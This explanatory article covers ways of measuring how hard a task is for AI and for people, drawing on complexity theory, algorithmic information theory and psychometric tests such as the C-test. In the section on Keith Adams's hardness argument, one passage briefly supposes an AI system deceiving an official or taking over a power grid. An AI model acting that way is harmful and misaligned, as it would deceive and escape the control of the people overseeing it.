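# Measuring how hard a task is for AI: computational and human standards of difficulty

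## Two ways of saying that a task is hard

The difficulty of a task is how much of some resource, or how much ability, a solver needs to do it to a given standard. Readers need a measure of difficulty to judge from a test score what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Computer scientists usually count resources such as steps of calculation, program length or energy. Psychologists and many people who evaluate AI systems measure how long a task takes people or what share of people can do it.

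These measures can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head, which people find hard, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Erdil writes that computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, while image programs matched people on the cats only in the 2010s. The 1950s date is slightly too late, because ENIAC, an early electronic computer, already had a multiplier for two numbers of up to ten digits each, according to the War Department's *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946). An article in Communications of the ACM gives the time for one such multiplication as about 2,800 microseconds.

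### Terms

A task is anything that a solver can attempt and that someone can mark as done or not done. A problem family is a general problem with many cases, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers, and 4,862,019,357 × 7,031,558,264 is one instance of that family. A capability is what a solver can do dependably across a problem family under stated conditions. Tests show only performance, which can fall short of capability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) repeats a warning that people and machines often take the same test in different ways, and that the difference can hide what one of them is able to do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring a side demand of a test that causes a model to fail even though it has the underlying ability.

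The computational frame measures difficulty by resources that are defined without reference to people, such as steps, program length, search or energy. Counting steps requires a primitive, an operation treated as one step, and the count depends on which primitive is chosen. A ten-digit multiplication on ENIAC is one step if the primitive is multiplication, 14 if it is the machine's addition cycle, and 280 if it is the clock pulse, since each cycle lasted 20 pulses.

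The human frame measures a task's difficulty by how well people do at it. Model-relative difficulty is how hard a task is for a particular AI model or group of models, given how their developers built and trained them.

An older blog post, *Hard Intangibles* (2006), makes a similar but more informal distinction between "human-hard" problems, which are difficult for human intuition, and "plain ol' hard" problems, which are difficult for any solver. Counting the edges of a four-dimensional cube is human-hard. Most people can picture a square and a cube and count their 4 and 12 edges, but nobody can picture the four-dimensional version. It is otherwise trivial, since the formula *n* · 2^(*n*−1), where *n* is the number of dimensions, gives 32 edges. The halting problem (deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop) is plain ol' hard because no general method exists.

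According to the post, the line between "plain hard" and human-hard is not always clear. Factoring large numbers looks hard in itself, but perhaps only because no mathematician has yet found a quick way to do it. The label "plain hard" is therefore often provisional, and is secure only where there is a proof. Human-hardness also depends on wording, because people reason well about a complicated situation when it is described in terms of other people and their relative power, and badly when it is described abstractly.

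### What a claim about difficulty has to fix

The claim "ten-digit multiplication is hard" is true or false only once we specify the solver, the resource counted, the standard of success and the set of instances. In everyday use, it means that an adult without paper (the solver) needs more time and working memory (the resource) than almost anyone has to get every digit right (the standard) for randomly drawn pairs of numbers (the instances). Changing any one of these can change whether the claim is true.

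Switching from one AI model to another can change how hard a task is as much as switching to ENIAC does. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) asked language models to compute twenty ten-digit products. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got all twenty right, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B got fourteen, and the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B got none. Mohsenvand then gave the tiny model a small trained add-on that let it read three cells of a written sheet at a time and output the next digit and carry, while ordinary software moved it along the sheet. This new solver got all twenty products right.

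A tool can have a similar effect. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes tests in which models added pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy fell significantly below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was allowed to run code. The question of whether a model can do a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the model can use.

The choice of resource matters even when the solver stays the same. If the adult has a pencil and we count only hours, ten-digit multiplication is tedious, but most people who remember the school method could finish it. Mohsenvand allowed each model 32,768 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), and all six of Qwen3.5-27B's failures on ten-digit products happened because it ran out of tokens. A larger allowance might well have raised its score. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people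 who design tests of AI agents, points out that clock time can also mislead, because it counts half an hour of wrestling with a problem the same as half an hour of waiting for software to compile.

As for the standard, Hernández-Orallo (2015) argues in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that difficulty makes no sense without a tolerance, ε. If the best possible result scores 1, a solver is acceptable when its expected score is at least 1 − ε, and difficulty is a property of the task together with the chosen ε. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small language models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems, none larger than three digits by four, with no room for written working. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% exactly right, which is poor if the answers must be exact. Its wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average, so at most 11% of them can have been off by a tenth or more, and the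 model is quite good at multiplication for somebody who needs a rough estimate.

The set of instances is the easiest of the four to overlook. Almost anyone can multiply 3,000,000,000 by 2,000,000,000 without paper, even though both numbers have ten digits. For the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested, products without carries, such as 40 × 22, were easier than products with several, such as 99 × 55.

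It isn't useful to assign a difficulty to a single instance on its own. Hernández-Orallo points out that if a task consisted only of 1252/626, a program that prints "2" would solve it without dividing. Even within a family of division problems, an instance's difficulty can still depend on how it is solved. For example, 13528/13528 looks easy to a person who notices that the two numbers are equal, while a division routine without that shortcut has to work through the digits.

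The claim about cats depends just as much on how the task is defined. Erdil's date of the 2010s is for drawing boxes or outlines around a familiar animal. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) sets a wider task, in which a program must outline every instance of whatever a short phrase names, such as "striped cat" or "yellow school bus". On the paper's main test, the system scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8, so in late 2025 the program reached about 74% of human performance. People also scored far below 100. Some of the phrases are ambiguous, such as "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. When human annotators cannot agree on what counts as success, their disagreement limits how precise any statement about difficulty can be.

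### Four achievements that people call hard

People also call different kinds of achievement "hard", and much apparent disagreement comes from confusing them. Carrying out a known method can be hard because it takes many steps or a lot of memory. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method involves a hundred products of single digits, and someone doing it mentally will lose track of them even if they know the method perfectly.

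Finding a method is a separate problem from running it, and almost all the difficulty can lie in one or the other. Mathematicians looked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 1637 until Andrew Wiles produced one in 1994. By contrast, anyone can state a method for solving a sudoku (try every way of filling the grid), but carrying it out by hand is hopelessly slow. Hernández-Orallo uses "difficulty" mainly for the effort of finding a working procedure, including search and checking, and distinguishes this from the computational complexity of the problem.

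A learner can fail to pick up a skill from examples even when it is capable of performing it. The clearest evidence comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers without written working. A two-layer network trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. The researchers then trained a two-layer network with the intermediate products and running sums included, and gradually removed them until only questions and answers remained. This network got 100% right. Two layers are therefore enough to perform the multiplication, but ordinary training on questions and answers alone did not teach the network how. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a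 follow-up, attributes the difficulty to the carries, which in multiplication can be much larger than one and span several columns.

Erdil's two dates reflect how hard it is to build a machine that has a skill. This difficulty changes over time because it depends on the hardware and ideas available to engineers. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that object recognition improved abruptly around 2012 or 2013 through the use of graphics chips, although most of the underlying science dated from the 1980s. Building a strong chess machine has also become easier. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, recalls that IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to beat the world champion narrowly in 1997, whereas a free program on a laptop would now beat any human player.

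A skill that took decades to build may need very little computation to run. Carion and colleagues' system processes an image with more than a hundred objects in 30 milliseconds on a single modern chip.

### The case for each way of measuring

The computational frame is attractive because it does not depend on human abilities. Newman's example is multiplying two thousand-digit numbers, which takes a few million very simple operations. A smartphone can do it using the energy in about 0.00003 grams of fat. A person would need weeks, because the human brain evolved for other work, and would almost certainly make mistakes. A resource count can also show where the difficulty lies, which a pass rate cannot. For this reason, *4OPS* (2026), a study of arithmetic puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, bases its difficulty labels on the smallest solutions an exact solver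 finds rather than on players' results. The frame is weakest for outlining the cats, because one can count the steps a particular program takes, but nobody knows how many the task itself requires.

The main argument for the human frame is that most readers of a test result care about how AI compares with people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, write that comparison with humans is critical for judging when AI can automate people's work and for informing policymakers and the public about risks, because everyone has some intuition about what humans can do. An employer can learn something about which jobs a system could take over from human completion times, but not from a count of operations. This is why some evaluators report a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete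 in about half of its attempts.

A unit based on human work can also be legitimate. James Watt defined horsepower by the work of a typical mill horse, and engineers then used it for machines that did work no horse could do. The essay *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* adds that scientists later measured power in watts, which are defined without reference to horses, but that no such replacement exists yet for intellectual work.

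The human frame has two weaknesses. Its results depend on which people take the test, and Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students. It also reveals little about the difficulty of tasks that everyone does well. Erdil suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the rest, so skills on which humans hardly differ, such as seeing, look easy however much machinery they need.

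On another view, difficulty is always relative to a solver, and neither frame gives a task's one true difficulty. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) provides fairly direct evidence for this. It compares people and AI models on 100 puzzles, measuring difficulty by response time for people and by the number of reasoning tokens for models. Arithmetic was the hardest type of puzzle for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. On this view, a designer who wants to know whether a task is hard for an AI agent has to try it on agents. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* recommends doing so to diagnose difficulty, though not to define it.

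The caution is sensible because, as Romero and colleagues observe, a population of AI models is a very volatile reference point. A task that counts as hard by this measure one year may count as easy the next without having changed. Difficulty is also only partly relative to who attempts the task. In the same puzzle experiment, people and models tended to agree on which puzzles were harder within a type, even though they disagreed across types. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* adds that many tasks are easy for both (noughts and crosses) or hard for both (predicting share prices). Researchers seldom mention these tasks because they find them dull or hopeless, which makes reversals like the one between multiplication and cats look more typical than they are.

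## Counting steps: difficulty in complexity theory

In computational complexity theory, a problem's difficulty is how fast the time or memory needed to solve it grows as the input gets longer. A theorist starts with a problem family, such as multiplying two *n*-digit numbers, and a machine model, which lists the operations that count as one step. The result is a function of *n* that depends on the best possible program for the problem, whether or not anyone has found it, and not on any particular solver.

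The school method of multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers therefore takes *n*² digit products, which is 100 for ten-digit numbers and a million for thousand-digit numbers. Adding up the products takes roughly another *n*² small additions, which about doubles the count. Theorists use big-O notation to ignore constant factors like this. A running time *T*(*n*) is O(*g*(*n*)) if there are constants *c* and *n*₀ such that *T*(*n*) ≤ *c* · *g*(*n*) for every *n* ≥ *n*₀. The school method takes O(*n*²) steps, so doubling the length of the numbers roughly quadruples the work. Memory can grow at a different rate from time. A pupil who writes out every row before adding stores about *n*² digits, while one who adds each row to a running total stores only a few times *n*.

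The *n*² figure describes one method, and the problem itself may be easier. A single program that achieves some rate proves that the problem is no harder than that. Proving that it is at least that hard requires ruling out every faster program, including those nobody has thought of, and for most problems nobody knows how to do this. Multiplication is much easier than *n*². The website Big O Speedrun, which tracks records for such growth rates, lists *n* log *n* as the classic bound. An OpenAI preprint of September 2026 lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵, and by 11 October others had lowered it by about 0.0015. The first improvement is far too small to speed up any physical computer, but it is still a lower growth rate, because the notation describes what happens as *n* increases without limit.

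### Which primitives matter

Many desktop processors can multiply two 64-bit numbers, which can be as large as about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, in a single instruction. Any two ten-digit numbers fit within this limit, so one instruction replaces the 100 digit products of the school method. Thousand-digit numbers do not fit, but a program can cut each of them into 52 blocks of 64 bits and apply the school method to the blocks. This takes 52² = 2,704 block products instead of a million digit products. For two thousand digits, it takes 10,816 instead of four million. Both counts quadruple, so using blocks still reduces the number of products by a factor of about 370. Blocks make the multiplication much faster, but the growth rate is O(*n*²) either way.

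Other changes of primitive can alter the growth rate, but only within limits. A Turing machine, the simplified computer used by the theory's founders, reads one cell of a long tape at a time, so it must move along the tape to reach a number that an ordinary computer reads at once. This can turn *n*² steps into roughly *n*⁴, but not into 2ⁿ, because a Turing machine can imitate each step of an ordinary computer in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the program's running time. Theorists draw their main dividing line between polynomial rates, such as *n*² or *n*⁴, and faster-growing ones partly because the line falls in the same place for all these machines, though quantum computers may be an exception.

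A primitive can also be too powerful. If a machine could multiply numbers of any length in one step, it could start with 2, square repeatedly, and have a number with more than a billion binary digits after thirty steps. Theorists have known since the 1970s that such a machine, given a few other ordinary operations, could quickly solve problems that look hopeless on real computers. They therefore limit the length of the numbers that one step can handle.

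### P, NP and NP-complete problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is the travelling salesman problem of deciding whether any round trip through a list of cities is shorter than a given distance. Finding such a trip may take a very long search, but anyone who has one can confirm it by adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without being given a proof.

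A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a program can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. A fast program for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast program for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, and so is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In 3-SAT, a version of SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, at least one of which must hold.

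Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no fast program exists for any NP-complete problem. Nobody had proved this by early November 2026, when the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it. Many people have looked for a fast SAT program and failed, and such a program would make every problem in NP easy. He finds the second reason more compelling, though neither is a proof.

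An NP-complete problem does not by definition need exponential time, though people often assume it does. The exponential time hypothesis is the stronger belief that, for some *c* > 0, every 3-SAT program takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. This hypothesis is false, and OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found independently on 16 October.

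According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This is eventually smaller than 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*, but still far larger than any polynomial. If we take the hidden constant as 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a formula with 65,536 variables is exactly *n*, which is no better than trying every combination of values. It falls to half of *n* only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The best algorithms for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, so two NP-complete problems can have very different best-known growth rates.

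### How two hypotheses about everyday problems fell

P includes both problems that take *n* steps and problems that take *n*¹⁰⁰. Researchers in fine-grained complexity study these exponents, and one of their standard examples is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given integers add up to zero. Testing every triple takes about *n*³/6 steps. A faster method sorts the list in ascending order and then, for each number in turn, starts one pointer at each end of the list. If the chosen number and the two at the pointers add up to less than zero, the left pointer moves right; if they add up to more, the right pointer moves left. Each chosen number requires at most *n* moves, so the whole search takes O(*n*²) steps.

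For decades nobody could improve on this more than slightly, and researchers adopted the hypothesis that no program solves 3SUM in O(*n*^(2−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. They made a similar assumption about the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network. The textbook method takes *n*³ steps for *n* points. Many other claims that a problem probably has no faster algorithm depended on these two hypotheses.

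*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses in October. Its algorithms take O(*n*^1.9992) steps for 3SUM and O(*n*^2.9995) for shortest paths. Both rely on solving a problem about matrices (tables of numbers). The product of two long, thin matrices, one *N* × *D* and the other *D* × *N*, has *N*² entries, but the program only has to compute a chosen set of about *N*²/√*D* of them. Computing those entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* operations, and computing the whole table takes slightly more than *N*². The new method starts from a recursive multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips every branch that no chosen entry depends on. The chosen entries share so many intermediate products that the number of operations drops to about *N*²/*D*^0.063.

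Other researchers had already translated 3SUM and shortest paths into this matrix problem to show that it was hard, since a fast method for it would have given fast methods for the other two. When the matrix problem turned out to be easier than expected, the same translations could be used as algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

For a list of a billion numbers, ignoring constants, the old method takes (10⁹)² = 10¹⁸ steps and the new one takes (10⁹)^1.9992. The old method therefore takes 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017 times as many steps, or about 1.7% more, and a hidden constant of 1.02 in the new method would cancel the gain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the actual constants as enormous. Even without them, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method took half as many steps as the old one. For practical purposes, 3SUM was as hard in November 2026 as it had been in September,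 although its place in the theory had changed completely.

Better exponents soon followed, and by 11 October the best result for 3SUM on Big O Speedrun was *n*^1.962, with a computer-checked proof. For a billion numbers, this would cut the old step count by more than half, again ignoring constants.

The result for 3SUM also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose we count only comparisons, each of which tests whether a weighted sum of a few input numbers is above, below or equal to zero, and treat all other work as free. If each comparison may involve three of the numbers, theorists have proved that the worst case requires at least about *n*² comparisons. If each may involve six, O(*n* log² *n*) comparisons are enough, which is close to the time needed to read the list. The proven *n*² bound was therefore weak evidence about real computers, which are not restricted to three-number comparisons.

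Solving 3SUM and proving something about 3SUM are difficult in different ways. A patient child could run the two-finger method on ten numbers, but specialists failed for decades to discover that a faster method exists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that an internal Anthropic model found one in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The 16 million tokens measure one model's effort in making a discovery, not the number of steps needed to solve 3SUM.

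The two quantities can also change independently. The first explanation of the matrix method took about 18 pages. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gives an argument of about seven pages, with weaker exponents, found with help from a swarm of AI agents. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then solved 3SUM by a different route in about five pages, and extended the result to finding five, seven or any larger odd number of entries that add up to zero. The proof became easier to follow within six weeks, while the difficulty of 3SUM stayed the same.

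### What a growth rate leaves out

Unless theorists state otherwise, a growth rate describes the worst case, so *T*(*n*) is the longest time a program takes on any input of length *n*. A few difficult inputs at each length are enough to make a problem hard in this sense. An average-case rate describes the expected time on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, and it can change with the distribution. Among sorting algorithms, quicksort takes *n*² steps on its worst inputs and merge sort only *n* log *n*, but quicksort is usually faster in practice. Cipher designers need problems that are hard on average, because a cipher that is secure only for a few keys is useless.

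NP-complete problems have many easy instances. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives several examples. By 2012, a program had solved a SAT formula from an airport planning problem with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses. The number of possible combinations of values has more than 125,000 digits, so the program can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Formulas from planning problems have a lot of regular structure that a solver can exploit, while the worst case may have none. Programs have also found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities.

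Often an approximate answer is good enough. By 2007, according to Branwen, researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company would hardly notice the difference, and accepting it turns an infeasible problem into a routine one. This allowed error is the tolerance ε in Hernández-Orallo's definition of difficulty. Tolerance does not help with every problem, however. Finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), and so is approximating the group's size, even roughly.

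A single instance, such as Hernández-Orallo's 1252/626, has no complexity class, since a program can print the answer in a constant number of steps. The same is true of any finite set of instances. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so in principle a program could look up every product in a table, and "multiplying ten-digit numbers" takes O(1) time. Multiplication has a meaningful growth rate only when the numbers can be of any length. Every test of an AI system consists of finitely many questions of limited length, so a complexity class cannot by itself explain why a model failed one of them.

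Many tasks fall outside complexity theory because they lack a precise rule for which outputs are correct, which a theorist needs to give a problem a growth rate. Multiplication has such a rule. When the task is to outline the cats in a photograph, the correct answer is whatever careful people would draw, and nobody has defined "cat" in terms of pixels. A theorist could substitute a formal task, such as matching a fixed set of labelled photographs, but because that set is finite, a table of stored outlines would match it perfectly and still fail on new photographs. The problem is worse for writing a tactful letter or choosing a good research question, because people agree less about what counts as success.

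### Does hardness limit what AI can do?

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, argues that an AI system, however capable, would face the same intractable problems as people do. According to Adams's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, nobody has a definition of intelligence from which to prove theorems, compute bounds or design a test, but hardness has such a definition. A hardness result about a problem covers every program that could solve it, including those that a cleverer mind might invent, and applies to any machine that works on known principles. Adams suggests that anyone who wants barriers around AI should make them out of intractable problems, as cryptographers do with ciphers. Adams also wants those who call for extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry, to base their case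 on something as rigorous as complexity theory.

The point about definitions is sound, since people who disagree about how many digit products the school method takes can count them, while people who disagree about whether a program is intelligent may mean different things by the word. But most of the limits Adams has in mind are conjectures. Adams acknowledges this for P and NP, and thinks a surprise is very unlikely. The refutations of October 2026 do not change that estimate much, because the exponential time hypothesis is a far stronger claim than P ≠ NP and, as Gasarch notes, 3SUM never had a theorem like the one that ties SAT to every problem in NP. Still, all three refuted hypotheses had wide support among experts, which is a reason to be cautious about any barrier that depends on an unproved hypothesis.

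A more serious gap is the missing link between hard problems and the acts that worry people. To show that complexity prevents an AI system from deceiving an official or taking over a power grid, for example, one would have to show that the act requires solving worst-case instances of an NP-hard problem exactly. Adams does not attempt this, and admits to having no complete translation from cryptography to AI safety.

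Branwen's essay is older and responds to a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam. In Branwen's account, Naam argues that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or similar, and that such tasks are feasible only at small sizes. The best agent could therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so it would earn only slightly greater rewards and make little difference in the long run.

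Branwen rejects almost every link in the argument. The first leaves out easy instances, approximate answers, and the option of changing the task. For example, a warehouse owner whose robots see poorly can paint lines on the floor. The claim about slightly larger cases leaves out constant factors, which big-O notation hides. Two solvers can have the same growth rate even if one is a million times faster.

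How much that speed helps depends on the problem. If a task takes *n*² steps, a solver that is a million times faster can handle inputs a thousand times as long in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster solver can handle only about 20 more variables, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Branwen writes as if extra speed could multiply the input size several times over, which is true of polynomial problems but not of those whose step count really doubles with each added variable. For the latter, Branwen's argument depends on avoiding the worst instances, and Naam's pessimism is justified where they can't be avoided.

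Small advantages can also matter more than the chain implies. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with a leading program's 3358 in 2016. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of about 0.94 per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

The strongest reason to doubt that complexity favours people over machines is that its limits apply to both. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would restrict every digital computer and plausibly the human brain, so it does not show how they differ. To outdo people, machines would only need better imperfect shortcuts than people have. When a Go board can be any size, working out which player can force a win is at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,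 a class that includes all of NP. Yet on the ordinary 19 × 19 board, programs play far better than any human, and by 2018 a human partner no longer improved their play.

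## Program length and search effort as measures of difficulty

A growth rate describes a whole problem family and gives no number to a single case. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, starts from the single case. It measures an object, written as a string of symbols, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is

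*K*(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program *p* such that *U*(*p*) = *x*

where *U* is the reference machine, the computer or programming language that runs the program.

A program can print "10" half a million times with one short loop, so the resulting string has a low *K*. A string with no pattern has a high *K*, because the program has to contain the string itself. Most strings have a high *K*. Fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs are shorter than 990 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits has a program that short.

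*K* leaves out running time, so a short program that runs for a century counts the same as an equally short one that finishes at once. Leonid Levin's version, *Kt*, adds the time on a logarithmic scale:

*Kt*(*x*) = the minimum, over all programs *p* that print *x*, of (length of *p* + log₂ of the steps *p* takes)

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, stress that time here means the number of steps the machine takes, because an object's complexity cannot depend on how fast a particular computer runs.

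The logarithm in *Kt* comes from blind search, which tries every possible program, shortest first. There are about 2^*L* programs of *L* bits, and running each of them for *t* steps takes 2^*L* · *t* steps in total. The logarithm of that number is *L* + log₂ *t*, so *Kt* is roughly the logarithm of the work needed to find the program this way. Adding one bit to the program's length doubles the work, as does doubling the running time.

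The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a third measure, logical depth, in 1988. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, among programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest. A row of zeros is shallow, and so is a random string, because the shortest program for either one finishes quickly. A table with the result of perfect play from every chess position with seven pieces is probably deep. A short program containing the rules of chess can fill in the table, but every known short program has to work through an enormous number of positions to do it.

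### The Tower of Hanoi and a random string

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers use to test language models, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

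Listing the solution move by move takes 2.7 million bits, at about 2.6 bits for each choice among six possible moves. A Python program that prints it needs 70 characters, or 560 bits at eight bits per character. If each move takes 16 steps, the running time adds 24 bits, so *Kt* is at most about 584. A typical random string of 1,000 bits needs a program of about 1,000 bits and perhaps 1,000 steps to print, so its *Kt* is about 1,010. The random string is therefore harder by *K* and *Kt*, but the puzzle is harder by logical depth because its short program has to print a million moves.

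Most people would probably say the puzzle looks harder, because they imagine carrying it out. At one move per second it takes twelve days without sleep, while copying out 1,000 digits at the same pace takes 17 minutes. But the string would be much harder to do from memory, because the rule for the disks takes only a few minutes to learn and very few people can learn 1,000 random digits by heart.

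Program length thus corresponds to what a solver has to know, and running time to what it has to do. *Kt* combines the two but gives time very little weight, so it is a reasonable measure of how hard a method is to find but a poor measure of how hard it is to carry out. Increasing the number of disks from 20 to 64 does not lengthen the program, and the extra moves add only 44 bits. The puzzle still scores far below the random string, even though a person making one move per second would need about 585 billion years to finish it.

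### From strings to tasks

Most tasks require more than one fixed string. When a single short answer is enough, as with 1252/626, a program can just print it. Hernández-Orallo therefore measures the policy, the program that does the task, and requires it to work across many instances.

One example is a test that psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. In Hernández-Orallo's version, two panels each show between 1 and 16 dots of various sizes, and the solver has to choose the panel with fewer dots. The first step is to set the tolerance ε. At ε = 0.2, a policy must be right at least 80% of the time, a threshold that many animal studies use.

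The second step is to ask which policies are acceptable at that tolerance. Counting the dots works. Hernández-Orallo also tries a policy that, without counting the dots, picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 86.75% of the time with 100 points per panel, 84.95% with 50, 74.6% with ten, and 57.5% with one. At a tolerance of 0.2, the 100-point and 50-point versions are acceptable, so a solver can pass without being able to count. At a tolerance of 0.1, none of the four versions is acceptable.

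The last step adds the length of each acceptable policy to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes on average. The difficulty of the task is the lowest of these sums. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), a chapter of Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds*, describes this as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy. The complexity of the task itself is not part of this measure, so a complicated environment can be easy if some short policy does well there.

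The result also depends on what the solver can remember. Suppose the task is to output the random string of 1,000 bits, and the tester shows the correct string after every attempt. On the first attempt, a successful program has to contain the whole string. After that, a solver that remembers earlier attempts needs only a short program that copies the string it was shown.

The difficulty of a single instance depends on the task it belongs to. Hernández-Orallo takes the policy that requires the least effort at each tolerance, from the loosest to the strictest, and assigns the instance the effort of the first policy that handles it. A simple program for letter series that handles only constant steps can continue aaaaaaa but not aacaeag, so the second series is harder. Under this definition, hard instances are the exceptions that low-effort general methods get wrong, and 1252/626 can be harder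 than 6/3 even though both equal 2.

### Letter series graded by *Kt*

The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the late 1990s, put these ideas into practice. The test taker sees the start of a series of letters and has to give the next one. The series a, d, g, j has a *Kt* of 9, and the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a *Kt* of 12. It alternates between a sequence that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every second letter, so the answer is g. The score adds up the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty, and the tester can weight harder levels more heavily.

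A series can have two equally simple explanations, which makes the "right" answer arbitrary. Strannegård, Nizamani and colleagues give the example 4, 7, 12, 20 in *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models*. If each number is the sum of the previous two plus one, the next is 33. If each number is four times the difference between the previous two, the next is 32. The C-test includes only series that have no other explanation about as simple as the shortest one.

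People did worse as *Kt* rose, and their scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, calls these results preliminary and notes that the easiest and hardest levels did little to distinguish between people. The results are still good evidence that a difficulty grade computed without human data can predict which series people find hard.

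The C-test worked less well as a measure of machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that researchers planned to give it to AI systems, but before they did, a program by Sanghi and Dowe (2003) took ordinary IQ tests and scored reasonably well on some of them. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) explains that the program relied on most IQ questions coming in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number. Bayesian Investor's *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a review of Hernández-Orallo's book, says the program was 960 lines of Perl and concludes that the C-test measures something too narrow to call intelligence.

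That is a fair objection to the C-test as a test of intelligence, but it does not show that the series were graded wrongly for difficulty. *Kt* measures the work of finding a pattern for a solver with no prior knowledge. The Perl program was built with its programmers' knowledge of what such questions look like, which removed most of the search.

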